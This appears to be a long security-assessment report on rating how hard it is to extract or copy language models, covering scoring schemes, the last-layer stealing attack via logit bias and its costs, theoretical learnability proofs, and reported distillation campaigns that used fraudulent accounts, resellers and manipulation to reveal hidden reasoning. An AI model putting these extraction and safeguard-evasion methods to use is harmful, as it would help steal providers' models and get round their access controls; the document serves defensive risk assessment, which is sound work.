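Common Criteria is an international standard for certifying the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. Its evaluation method, also published as ISO/IEC 18045, includes a way to calculate attack potential, the effort an attacker needs to succeed. *The public domain* (Ruiz Gualda, 2009) lists the five factors in the calculation: elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity and equipment. Developers use attack potential to state how capable an attacker they assumed, and evaluators use it to judge whether the product resists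 such an attacker.

Each factor earns points, and the assessor adds them up. Harm doesn't enter the calculation. The general table in version 3.1 of the method gives these values:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to one day 0; one week 1; two weeks 2; one month 4; two months 7; three months 10; four months 13; five months 15; six months 17; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
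| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none means that the attack can't succeed |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

An attack that scores up to 9 points in total requires only basic attack potential. A total of 10 to 13 requires enhanced-basic potential, 14 to 19 moderate and 20 to 24 high. Anything above 24 is "beyond high".

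An assessor can score three of the five factors from the insurance firm's threat model. The attack takes about a month (4 points), the two engineers are proficient (3) and they use only public documentation (0). The other two factors are open to argument. The window of opportunity is unlimited if the provider tolerates the traffic, but an assessor might call it moderate because the firm needs ten days of access and could be noticed. Rented processors are standard equipment in machine learning, but an assessor used to testing smart cards might call them specialised.

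The same method can score the large attack costed earlier. Its five engineers, working in parallel, would need 125 working days, or nearly six months.

| Factor | Insurance firm, lowest reasonable points | Insurance firm, highest | Large attack, lowest | Large attack, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4 | 4 | 17 | 17 |
| Expertise | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
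| Equipment | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 7 (basic) | 15 (moderate) | 20 (high) | 37 (beyond high) |

The firm's attack could fall into any of the three lowest bands, depending on how the assessor interprets "specialised" and "moderate". That range is wide, but a reader can trace it to those two words. The method also separates the firm's attack from the large one under every interpretation, whereas CVSS would give both the same complexity value if neither had to evade safeguards.

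Some features of the table fit extraction badly. It doesn't count money directly, so the large attack's $440,000 in query fees adds no points. Elapsed time affects the score a lot, but the number of people hardly does, since several proficient engineers still add only 3 points in total. If the large attack used ten engineers instead of five and finished in three months, the amount of work would be the same, but the score would fall by 7 points. Knowledge of the product adds up to 11 points, although a functional extraction needs almost no such knowledge.

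Specialists in other fields have adapted the method to their own products. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), an EU document, adds access to samples of the device as a separate factor from the window of opportunity. For language models, the obvious equivalent would be the number of usable answers the attacker needs, with more points as that number rises from thousands to millions. An assessor who adds such a factor should say so, because the total would no longer be comparable with the standard bands.

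### Fifty-six attacks in four scoring systems

In December 2024, Mansour Bahar and Wazan published the broadest test of whether general scoring systems work for attacks on language models. They collected 56 attacks, eight of each of seven types, and scored them all with CVSS 3.1, DREAD, the OWASP method and SSVC. SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization) is a decision tree that produces a priority instead of a number. The four priorities, from lowest to highest, are defer, scheduled, out-of-cycle and immediate. Its nearest equivalent to a difficulty factor is whether an attacker can automate the attack.

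Scoring 56 attacks by hand would have taken experts months, so the researchers had three language models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Perplexity AI, score them instead. They averaged the three answers for each factor and reviewed the reasoning themselves. When they found a misunderstanding, they questioned the model until it changed its answer. For example, GPT-4o first took discoverability to mean how much researchers know about an attack and gave one jailbreak an 8, which it lowered to a 5 after a clarification.

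They checked the procedure on nine software flaws that already had official scores. The models matched the official attack complexity on all nine and the full CVSS vector on seven. For SSVC, eight of the nine differed in at least one value. The agreement on CVSS is encouraging, but the flaws date from 2014 to 2019 and their scores are public, so the models' training data may have included those scores.

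The eight attacks listed under model extraction received these scores:

| Attack | What it recovers | DREAD | CVSS complexity | CVSS score | OWASP level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User data extraction | Memorised personal data | 7.6 | High | 6.8 | High |
| LLM Tricks | Training data | 7.4 | Low | 8.6 | High |
| PII Leakage | Personal data | 8.0 | Low | 8.6 | High |
| ETHICIST | Training data | 7.0 | High | 6.8 | High |
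| Scalable Extraction | Training data | 6.2 | High | 6.8 | High |
| Output2Prompt | Users' prompts | 6.8 | High | 6.8 | High |
| PII-Compass | Phone numbers | 6.8 | High | 6.8 | Critical |
| Alpaca vs Vicuna | Training data | 6.4 | Low | 8.6 | High |

As the second column shows, these numbers don't measure how hard it is to copy a model. Mansour Bahar and Wazan define model extraction as recreating a model's functionality, but all eight of their examples recover training data, personal data or prompts, and none trains a surrogate model. The study's CVSS scores of 6.8 and 8.6 for "model extraction" are therefore scores for different attacks.

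The study is still useful for showing how the scoring systems behave. The CVSS vectors for these eight attacks differ only in complexity. All eight attacks work over the network, need no privileges or action by another user, change the scope and damage only confidentiality. The difference between 6.8 and 8.6 therefore comes entirely from complexity, which has only two possible values. Mansour Bahar and Wazan consider complexity the most useful CVSS factor for this reason, and say that it reflects the expertise an attack requires. But CVSS 3.1 leaves out expertise, so the factor seems to have worked well partly because the raters used it to mean something else.

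Which attacks rate worst also depends on the system. Alpaca vs Vicuna, which uses one language model to extract data from another, has the second-lowest DREAD score of the eight but ties for the highest CVSS score. User data extraction, Carlini and colleagues' attack on GPT-2, has high complexity in CVSS but gets 8 out of 10 for ease of exploitation in DREAD. SSVC gives all eight the top priority, "immediate". Surprisingly, it counts every attack except Scalable Extraction as automatable.

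Small scoring differences can change an attack's level, as an accidental repeat in the list of 56 shows. PII Leakage appears under both model extraction and membership inference (working out whether a given text was in the training data), so the models scored it twice. Its DREAD and CVSS values were identical both times, but five of the fifteen OWASP factors differed by one point each. Those differences raised the average impact from 5.7 to 6.1, past the threshold of 6, which moved the attack from high to critical.

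The scores also cast doubt on the claim that DREAD's factors are independent. Across the eight extraction attacks, the correlation between reproducibility and exploitability is 0.87, where 1 would mean they rise and fall together perfectly. Eight cases scored by language models are weak evidence, but the result makes sense because an attack that is easy to carry out once through an API is usually easy to repeat. When the two factors overlap this much, the DREAD average counts much the same thing twice.

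### Does a narrow spread mean a bad scoring system?

Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that all four systems are inadequate for rating attacks on language models, because the scores vary too little to distinguish the attacks. For the numerical systems, they measured spread with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The damage scores of the eight extraction attacks average 8 with a standard deviation of 0.71, so the coefficient is about 9%, compared with about 17% for reproducibility.

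For systems with named values they used entropy:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the share of attacks with each value. H is 0 if every attack has the same value and 1 if the attacks are split evenly between two values. Attack complexity is high for five of the eight extraction attacks and low for three, which gives an entropy of 0.95, close to the maximum of 1 for two values. The other seven CVSS factors have an entropy of 0.

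The researchers are right that a factor with no variation can't help anyone rank these attacks. The attack vector is "network" in 55 of the 56 attacks, so an assessor learns almost nothing from it. The value is still correct, since attacks on a hosted model do come over the network, and the factor is useful to a team that also has to rank flaws that require physical access to the machine. Low variation can mean that a scoring system misses real differences or that the attacks are similar, and the study has no independent measure of danger to show which.

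The rating procedure also affected the spread of scores. Averaging three raters' scores pulls extremes towards the middle. But when GPT-4o gave two jailbreaks identical OWASP scores, the researchers asked it for distinct evaluations, and it changed several values by a point. The arithmetic also contains some errors. Four white-box jailbreaks have the same CVSS values, but three score 7.5 and the fourth 7.1, although identical values should give identical scores.

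Two of the study's suggestions would still help with extraction. One is to give attack complexity more levels, such as minimal, medium and very high, so that the insurance firm could be rated between a pasted prompt and a national laboratory. The other is to include success rates. For extraction, this would require a test of success. An assessor who had one could report, for example, that an attack reached 90% agreement in three of five attempts, instead of giving it a 5 for reproducibility.

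### Newer schemes for AI

Security groups have begun to write scoring systems specifically for AI, but they have concentrated on agents, AI systems that take actions such as sending emails or running programs. The 2025 draft of OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) combines a CVSS score with a score for features that make agents risky, such as autonomy and tool use. Functional extraction doesn't depend on those features, since the target only has to answer questions. An assessor who scored the insurance firm's attack with AIVSS would still rely on CVSS to rate its difficulty, and CVSS doesn't count the firm's skill, data or money.

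The severity scale in MAESTRO, a method for modelling threats to agents, does not include difficulty. MAESTRO's *Risk Scoring Methodology* defines severity as a threat's potential impact if someone successfully exploits it. For example, a threat with limited data exposure or a minor financial impact has medium severity. On this scale, the insurance firm's copy would have the same severity whether it took two engineers a month or a hundred engineers a year, so the assessor has to record the difficulty separately.

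## Checking a rating against measured difficulty

Every score in these schemes starts with a judgement, such as whether fine-tuning counts as specialised. Researchers have also measured difficulty more directly, by running attacks and counting the queries and dollars, by computing a number from the target model itself, or by proving how many queries are enough. An assessor can check a rating against these results if they concern the same attack. The most precise results concern parameter recovery, which the insurance firm doesn't need.

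### How scores reveal the last layer

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, through the company's API and with its permission. Their attack exploits the gap between a model's long list of token scores, z, and the much shorter list of internal numbers behind it, called the hidden state, g. The final layer multiplies the h numbers in g by a matrix W, which has one row for each token:

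z = W g

In LLaMA, an open model from Meta, h is between 4,096 and 8,192 depending on the version, and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. For any prompt, the list of scores is a weighted sum of the h columns of W.

A toy model with three tokens and a hidden state of two numbers shows how this helps an attacker. Let the rows of W be (1, 0) for token A, (0, 1) for token B and (1, 1) for token C. Three prompts might then give these scores:

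| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state (secret) | (2, 1) | (1, 3) | (3, 2) |
| Score for A | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Score for B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Score for C | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The attacker sees only the scores. The third column equals 1.4 times the first plus 0.2 times the second, so it adds no new information, and the column for any further prompt would also be a weighted sum of the first two. A singular value decomposition detects this by splitting the table of scores into independent directions and giving each a value for its size. Here the values are 8.66, 1.73 and 0, and two are above zero, so the hidden state has two numbers.

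The decomposition also gives the directions. After scaling each direction by its value, the attacker has a matrix with rows (3.54, 1.22), (3.54, −1.22) and (7.07, 0). This is W multiplied by a 2 × 2 matrix that the attacker doesn't know. As in W, the last row is the sum of the other two. More queries can't reveal the unknown matrix, because doubling every number in W and halving every hidden state would leave all the scores unchanged. Commercial models usually fix the length of the hidden state just before the last layer, and Carlini and colleagues show that this can narrow the unknown matrix to a rotation.

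Real scores contain rounding errors, so the surplus values are tiny instead of zero, and the attacker looks for the point where the values drop most sharply. On five of six open models, this gave the size of the hidden state to within one dimension. On the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768, and the researchers concluded that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

### What the last layer cost

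No commercial API returned the full list of scores. OpenAI's API returned probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the score of chosen tokens, a setting called logit bias. The researchers could work out the full list by combining many of these answers.

| OpenAI model | Cost of finding the hidden size | Cost of recovering the last layer | Queries for the last layer |
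|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | $1 | $4 | Under 20 million |
| Babbage | $2 | $12 | Under 40 million |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) | Under 400 million (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) | Under 400 million (estimate) |

The paper's abstract gives a cost of under $2,000 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, but that figure applies only to the first of the two versions. The figures for both versions are estimates because the researchers chose not to recover that layer, which would have exposed the weights.

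An assessor should check the number of queries as well as the price. At the insurance firm's limit of 2,000 queries a day, an attack that needs 20 million queries would take 27 years, even though the queries cost only $4. The attack was cheap for someone the provider allowed to send millions of short requests.

The researchers warned the affected providers in December 2023. Google changed its API after the standard 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. According to the researchers' blog post *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), both companies limited queries that combine logit bias with probabilities. This makes the attack more expensive but doesn't rule it out. Carlini and colleagues estimate that the combination makes the attack ten times cheaper, so extracting Ada's last layer without it might have cost about $40. Anthropic had never offered logit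 bias, so its models weren't vulnerable. In January 2024, an assessor could therefore have rated the same attack as cheap against OpenAI and infeasible against Anthropic.

### Why one layer is not the whole model

In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the last layer has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or about 131 million, which is less than 2% of the total. It can't generate text by itself because it needs the hidden states that the earlier layers produce.

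Going one layer deeper is much harder than repeating the attack. The method relies on the last step being a plain matrix multiplication, while the layers before it also apply non-linear functions. In their post, the researchers answer "Probably not" to the question of whether the attack could extend to the entire model, but they leave open the possibility that a different method could.

*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) gives a more basic reason. In a toy model with 64 hidden numbers, Khilar could change 1,792 of the 2,048 degrees of freedom in one weight matrix below the last layer without altering any output, because the model's inputs never exercised them. Adding two neurons that cancelled each other out also left every output the same. An attacker who sees only outputs can't recover such details, however many queries they send. The paper is a preprint by an independent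 researcher about a very small network, and it leaves a proof for realistic models to later work.

If the same holds for commercial models, even "high" understates the difficulty of recovering every weight exactly. This shouldn't raise the rating for functional extraction, though, since an attacker who wants only to copy the model's behaviour can ignore weights that don't affect the outputs.

The distinction also helps explain why the experts consulted for RAND's 2024 report disagreed so widely about parameter recovery. Their answers ranged from "very easy", which was close to the truth for the last layer of Ada, to "obviously infeasible", which may be right for a complete set of weights.

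### Model Recovery Complexity

Measuring difficulty by running an attack takes time, and the result may be out of date once somebody invents a better attack. *MER-Inspector* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a score called Model Recovery Complexity (MRC), which the owner computes from the target model. A lower score should mean the model is easier to copy.

They assume a very strong attacker who can send unlimited queries, sees the target's full output probabilities, and has its architecture, starting weights and all its training inputs, but not the correct labels. They also use neural tangent kernel theory, which treats the model as approximately linear in its weights and works best for extremely wide networks.

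Two bounds follow from this. The first limits the fidelity gap, G, which is the probability that the surrogate and target disagree on an input:

G ≤ E + 4K × MRC × √Tr(Θ) / (γN) + S

E is the share of training inputs on which the surrogate disagrees with the target or agrees by no more than a margin γ. K is the number of classes, N is the number of training inputs, and S is an allowance for the limited sample. The matrix Θ records how similarly the two inputs in each pair affect the model's weights, and Tr(Θ) is the sum of its diagonal entries.

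The second bound limits the surrogate's generalisation error, which is how often it gives the wrong answer on new inputs. This error is at most G plus the target's own error, because the surrogate can be wrong only where the target is wrong or the two disagree. One of the targets, an image classifier called ResNet20, was wrong on 9.1% of test images and disagreed with its surrogate on 18.7%. The surrogate could therefore be wrong on at most 27.8% of the images, and it was wrong on 19.7%.

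MRC comes from the middle term of the first bound:

MRC = Δᵀ Θ⁻¹ Δ

Here Δ lists how much the target's outputs changed during training. Suppose a model has one weight and one training input, and its output rises by 2 whenever the weight rises by 1. Then Θ is 2², or 4. If training raised the output by 6, the weight rose by 3, and MRC is 6 × ¼ × 6 = 9, the square of the weight's change. A low score means the target's weights needed to move only a little from their starting point to produce the trained behaviour.

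Zhang and colleagues describe MRC as the distance between the target's weight change and the surrogate's, but their formula gives a different quantity, the squared size of the change that the surrogate can learn. Judging by their proof, the first bound also seems to need the square root of MRC. These problems wouldn't change how the score ranks models, but they are reasons to rely on the experiments more than the theory.

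### How well the score works

Computing Θ for a dataset of 50,000 training images would take over 1,000 GPU-hours, so the researchers used 400 images. The model classified half of these very clearly, and the other half were close calls. They computed Θ after training, because it changes a lot early in the training of real networks, and adjusted it so they could invert it reliably. For one large classifier, computing a version with 100 images took 269 seconds, while even a simple extraction attack took 2,980 seconds.

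Researchers trained 16 image classifiers from four families on each of five datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, FashionMNIST, STL-10 and CelebA). They then extracted each classifier and recorded the copy's fidelity. They tested how well the targets' accuracy, MRC or both predicted which of two targets was easier to copy. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

| Pairs of targets | Accuracy alone | MRC alone | Both |
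|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 53.70% | 88.89% | 79.63% |
| Different families | 89.78% | 55.38% | 93.01% |
| All pairs | 85.00% | 70.42% | 89.58% |

MRC works well for comparing similar models but is little better than guessing for comparing models of different kinds. Overall, the target's accuracy was the main predictor of difficulty, and more accurate targets were easier to copy. The number of parameters predicted very little, so an assessor can't assume that a bigger model is harder to extract.

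The score also did worse in more realistic conditions. When the attacker saw only the chosen class, not the probabilities, MRC alone was right for 51.67% of all pairs, and adding it to accuracy raised the success rate only from 91.67% to 92.08%.

Zhang and colleagues didn't test MRC on generative language models, and there are good reasons to doubt that it would work for them. One of the four families, LeViT, uses transformers, as most language models do. On CIFAR-10, the LeViT models should have been among the easiest to copy according to MRC, but their copies had the lowest fidelity of all.

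The calculation would also be far larger for a language model. Θ has a row for every combination of input and class, so 400 images and ten classes give 4,000 rows. For CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the researchers kept to 4,000 rows by cutting the sample to 40 images. If each token in a 32,000-token vocabulary counted as a class, a single prediction would need 32,000 rows. An outside assessor would also need the target's weights and training data.

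Even a working version wouldn't give a level directly, because the scores only compare models and no threshold separates "low" from "high". An owner might use MRC to find out which of two similar classifiers is safer to publish, but couldn't use it to justify a "medium" rating for the insurance firm's attack.

### Fidelity against the query budget

A curve of fidelity against the number of queries is closer to what an assessor needs. Suppose an assessor trains copies of the insurance target on 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 replies, and the copies agree with the target on 78%, 86% and 91%, respectively, of complaints not used in training. The attack passes the 90% test between 5,000 and 20,000 queries, so the firm's budget is enough, but not by a large margin.

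For parameter recovery, the curve is more like a step. An attacker needs more than 2,048 full lists of scores to find that Pythia-1.4B, an open model, has a hidden size of 2,048. Until then, the attacker can't tell how many independent directions the model's scores vary in, and collecting many more lists afterward doesn't change the answer.

The effect of extra queries on functional extraction depends on the attack and the measure. Liu and colleagues compared budgets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries. SODA, an attack that trains on pairs of answers, one from the target and one from the surrogate, gained slightly in accuracy as the budget grew, but at 10,000 queries the surrogate's text had become much less like the target's. With QEDKS, an attack that writes its own follow-up questions, accuracy fell while the text stayed similar to the target's. An assessor who plotted only one measure could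 therefore conclude either that extra queries help or that they don't.

An attacker with 10,000 replies can also train a copy on only 1,000 of them and keep the better one, so a larger budget doesn't make extraction harder even when the curve falls. For a rating, the assessor should plot the best result reached within each query budget, so that the curve can never fall as the budget grows.

These curves also have only three points and come from one pair of models. Liu and colleagues plot changes from the 100-query result, so the curves don't show how capable the surrogate was before any extraction. Their fidelity measure compares the meaning of open-ended answers, while the insurance firm needs matching decisions. These limits make the graph unsuitable for estimating the firm's required budget.

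### Proofs that queries are enough

*Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) proves that an attacker can learn a language model from a simplified class by querying it, even in the worst case. The attacker chooses the beginning of a text and receives a random continuation, without seeing any probabilities.

A model has low rank if, for any beginning of a text, a short list of S numbers is enough to predict what follows. For example, if a model only tracks whether a text is formal or casual, the probabilities of all possible continuations are a mixture of two patterns, however long the beginning is, so S is 2. The attacker has to learn those two patterns and how each new word shifts the mixture.

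The main obstacle is that small errors can multiply with every word. Liu and Moitra's algorithm corrects the estimate at each step to prevent this. They prove that the attacker can, with high probability, approximate the target's distribution to any chosen accuracy, using a number of queries polynomial in the vocabulary size O, the text length T, S and the inverse of the permitted error.

"Polynomial" means that the number of queries doesn't grow exponentially, but it can still be enormous. If the attack took S × O × T queries, with S = 1,000, O = 100,000 and T = 1,000, it would need 100 billion queries. They would cost $800 million at the $0.008 per exchange assumed for the small attack earlier. The actual number could be higher, because the theorem doesn't guarantee that S × O × T queries are enough.

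Real language models may not have low rank in this sense. In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) use a related property that researchers have observed in modern models. A low-rank matrix closely approximates the matrix of log probabilities of many tokens after many different texts. Golowich, Liu and Shetty prove that an efficient algorithm can learn any model with this property, and believe this is the first such guarantee for a class that plausibly includes modern language models.

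This is closer to practice, but the proof assumes that the attacker can query the model's token scores. The insurance firm gets only text, so the result doesn't apply to its attack. Golowich and colleagues note that some models with this property are hard to learn without such queries.

These newer proofs allow a small error and assume a structure that makes extraction easier, so they don't contradict Jagielski and colleagues' hardness result, which concerns exact agreement with specially built networks. Neither kind of result gives the number of queries needed to copy a particular commercial model.

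### Moving from a result to a rating

A successful attack sets an upper limit on difficulty under the same conditions. A failed attempt is weaker evidence, because a better method might succeed later. Carlini and colleagues had known of their method since 2020 but only realised in October 2023 that it would work on commercial models. An assessor who rated last-layer recovery "infeasible" in 2022 because nobody had done it would have been wrong.

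The upper limit also applies only under the conditions in which it was measured. Ada's $4 price depended on two API settings, and a fidelity curve depends on the surrogate and the questions. For the insurance firm's assessor, the most useful measurement to support a "medium" rating would be a small authorised trial on the actual target, using home-insurance complaints and the firm's own open model. Without such a trial, the assessor can cite the closest published experiment and list the differences next to the rating.

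## Checking a rating against recorded campaigns and safeguards

Recorded campaigns are a useful second check on a rating because they involve a provider that is trying to stop the attack, which published experiments seldom do. Nearly all the figures come from two US companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Outsiders can't inspect their logs, and both compete with the companies they accuse, so an assessor should quote each figure as the provider's claim. The providers call these campaigns "distillation attacks" or "adversarial distillation", which here means functional extraction without permission.

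### Anthropic's first disclosure

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of copying Claude's abilities to improve their own models. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers that run large networks of false accounts.

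MiniMax targeted Claude's skill at coding and using software tools. Moonshot targeted these too, along with data analysis and computer vision. DeepSeek's much smaller campaign focused on reasoning. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, producing scores it could use to train its own model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers.

Anthropic says it traced the traffic using IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same operators. Some of Moonshot's requests carried metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. Anthropic caught MiniMax while it was still collecting data. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release, which suggests an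 experienced team with a flexible system.

### Seven companies by September

Anthropic published much larger numbers seven months later in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes campaigns by seven Chinese companies since the first disclosure.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Over 3,500 at the peak |
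| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | No figure |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 |
| SenseTime | No figure; bought transcripts from data vendors | No figure | No figure |
| MiniMax | No figure; ran its own reselling service through a shell company | No figure | No figure |

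The five counts add up to about 190 million exchanges. DeepSeek's count for two weeks in July is 80 times its total in the February disclosure. The campaigns may have grown that much, but Anthropic may also have become better at finding them.

An assessor can't treat these counts as the size of a training set. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Xiaomi had Claude judge the quality of answers. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly passed its own customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's replies, keeping at least some of the exchanges for training. Using Moonshot's 23 million as the number of queries in the cost formula could greatly overestimate the cost of the copying alone.

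The counts may also include other people's traffic. Anthropic says that resellers hide extraction among ordinary customers' requests, and that some accounts in one of Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. But the table leaves out any campaigns that Anthropic never noticed.

### OpenAI and the US agencies

Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes a letter that OpenAI sent to the US House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026. In it, OpenAI says that Chinese developers have moved beyond collecting a model's reasoning and now also generate synthetic data, clean it in bulk and train their models on preferences between answers. Just Security reports OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek employees wrote code to get access to US models. OpenAI also mentioned university research laboratories, according to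 The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). A university laboratory usually has far less money than Alibaba, so these cases would be useful to an assessor if OpenAI published details.

On 30 September, OpenAI gave a fuller account of one campaign in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The operators wanted "protected reasoning", the record a model keeps as it works through a task, which OpenAI hides from users. They manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning in a visible form, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and related activity by more than 15,000 users. OpenAI says it had ended the campaign by 28 July.

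OpenAI attributed a core group of these users to people associated with Moonshot, but wasn't sure that everyone involved worked for the same organisation. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) points out that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for this. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* adds that OpenAI didn't say how often the requests succeeded, which models they targeted or how many of the users had links to Moonshot.

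The evidence that the weakness was real is better. Independent researchers tested OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's services in early July and recovered hidden reasoning. OpenAI investigated and confirmed the related weaknesses that researchers reported to it. After the providers acknowledged the report, the researchers could no longer carry out the same attacks. This evidence supports the providers' claims about what was possible in July, but not about who did it.

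CNAS describes a White House memorandum of 23 April that blames foreign entities, mainly in China, for deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They say these companies extracted billions of tokens from several US developers' models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy.

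Two details in this advisory may be wrong. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025, after that period and months after R1, so DeepSeek could have used it for a later update but not for the original R1. The agencies also say Moonshot took a lot of data from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's top public model at the time. But Anthropic says only one distillation case in its September report involved a model of that class or above, and it describes such an attempt under Zhipu, not Moonshot.

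### Denials, critics and the missing test of success

The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to Fox News when it published *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* in February. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September figures. In July, Moonshot denied that its Kimi K3 model was made by distillation. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said it was too soon to know if the Chinese company had copied from OpenAI in this way. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China's government has threatened "countermeasures" if the United States uses the allegations to hold back Chinese AI.

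Many critics think the US companies have little right to complain. Computer Weekly notes that many have accused these companies of training on others' work without permission, and the headline of Lichtenberg's *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (2026) includes the jibe "How the turn tables". Others see distillation as ordinary practice. Tom's Hardware cites a newspaper report that Thinking Machines, a US company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data for its own model.

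Whether the copying is fair doesn't affect its complexity, although the skill it takes can't be rare if the practice is this common.

A bigger problem for an assessor is that nobody outside the accused companies knows how much the copying improved their models. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial" but that Anthropic couldn't quantify them precisely. Anthropic later said that Alibaba used the data to train three versions of its Qwen model. Measuring the effect would require training the same Qwen model with and without Claude's answers, which only Alibaba can do. Anthropic also says that distillation brought significant gains in its own research with fewer exchanges than these companies collected, so a real benefit is plausible.

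The disclosures therefore lack the test of success that a threat model needs. The figure of 151 million exchanges describes how much Alibaba collected and doesn't show how good the resulting copy is. An assessor can use the campaigns as evidence of what attackers tried and which obstacles they met, but shouldn't record any of them as a successful extraction of Claude.

### Was access, data or training the hard part?

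All seven companies in Anthropic's September report already develop AI models, and they had engineers, processors and training software before they queried Claude. Their campaigns are good evidence that such companies consider extraction worthwhile, but very weak evidence that a novice could do it. They are also little help in judging the insurance firm, whose 20,000 queries would be about one for every 7,500 of Alibaba's. A provider looking for industrial campaigns might never notice such a small attack.

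Getting access seems to have taken the most effort, at least of the work a provider could see. The companies had to get round a ban on customers in China, so they needed false identities, resellers and replacements for closed accounts. MiniMax allegedly set up a reselling business that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently to collect its users' conversations. A legitimate business in a supported country doesn't face the ban, so it can get access much more easily than DeepSeek, even if both want the same data. Resellers also lower the skill an attacker needs, since anyone who pays them can use accounts that somebody else created.

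Getting suitable prompts was apparently not hard. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek used requests from their own customers, and Xiaomi replayed its users' conversations through Claude. SenseTime bought transcripts for some of its data. An attacker who buys transcripts needs no query budget and isn't directly constrained by the provider's limits, but can't choose the questions. This matters little for copying general coding ability, because many users ask for help with code, but the insurance firm probably wouldn't find many home-insurance complaints in purchased conversations.

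The providers can't see how hard training was, because it happens on the attacker's computers. If Alibaba spent months on failed runs, Anthropic's figures wouldn't show it. Anthropic argues that extraction on this scale requires advanced chips. That is plausible, but it doesn't separate the computing power used for copying from what the companies used for other training.

The query costs are easier to estimate. At the $0.044 per exchange assumed for the large attack earlier, DeepSeek's first 150,000 exchanges would cost $6,600, MiniMax's 13 million would cost $572,000, and Alibaba's 151 million would cost $6.6 million. The real bills could be higher, since programming tasks often produce long exchanges. They could also be much lower. Anthropic says that resellers use stolen cards and keys, and the US agencies say that the companies shared subscriptions among teams of developers to save money.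 Still, the estimates differ too much for one rating to cover all these campaigns. In Nevo and colleagues' scheme, a professional with $10,000 could have paid for DeepSeek's exchanges, while Alibaba's would exceed an OC3 attacker's $1 million budget.

### What account checks, rate limits and detection achieve

The same campaigns are also evidence about safeguards, because the companies kept collecting data while Anthropic was trying to stop them. A limit on each account's queries seems to have little effect on an attacker with thousands of accounts. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, which is at most about 860 per account. Accounts averaged about 280 exchanges a day in Zhipu's reasoning campaign, 13 in Xiaomi's and 6 for the customer requests that Moonshot passed on. Users in OpenAI's July case averaged about two requests a day. All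 of these rates are below the insurance firm's limit of 2,000.

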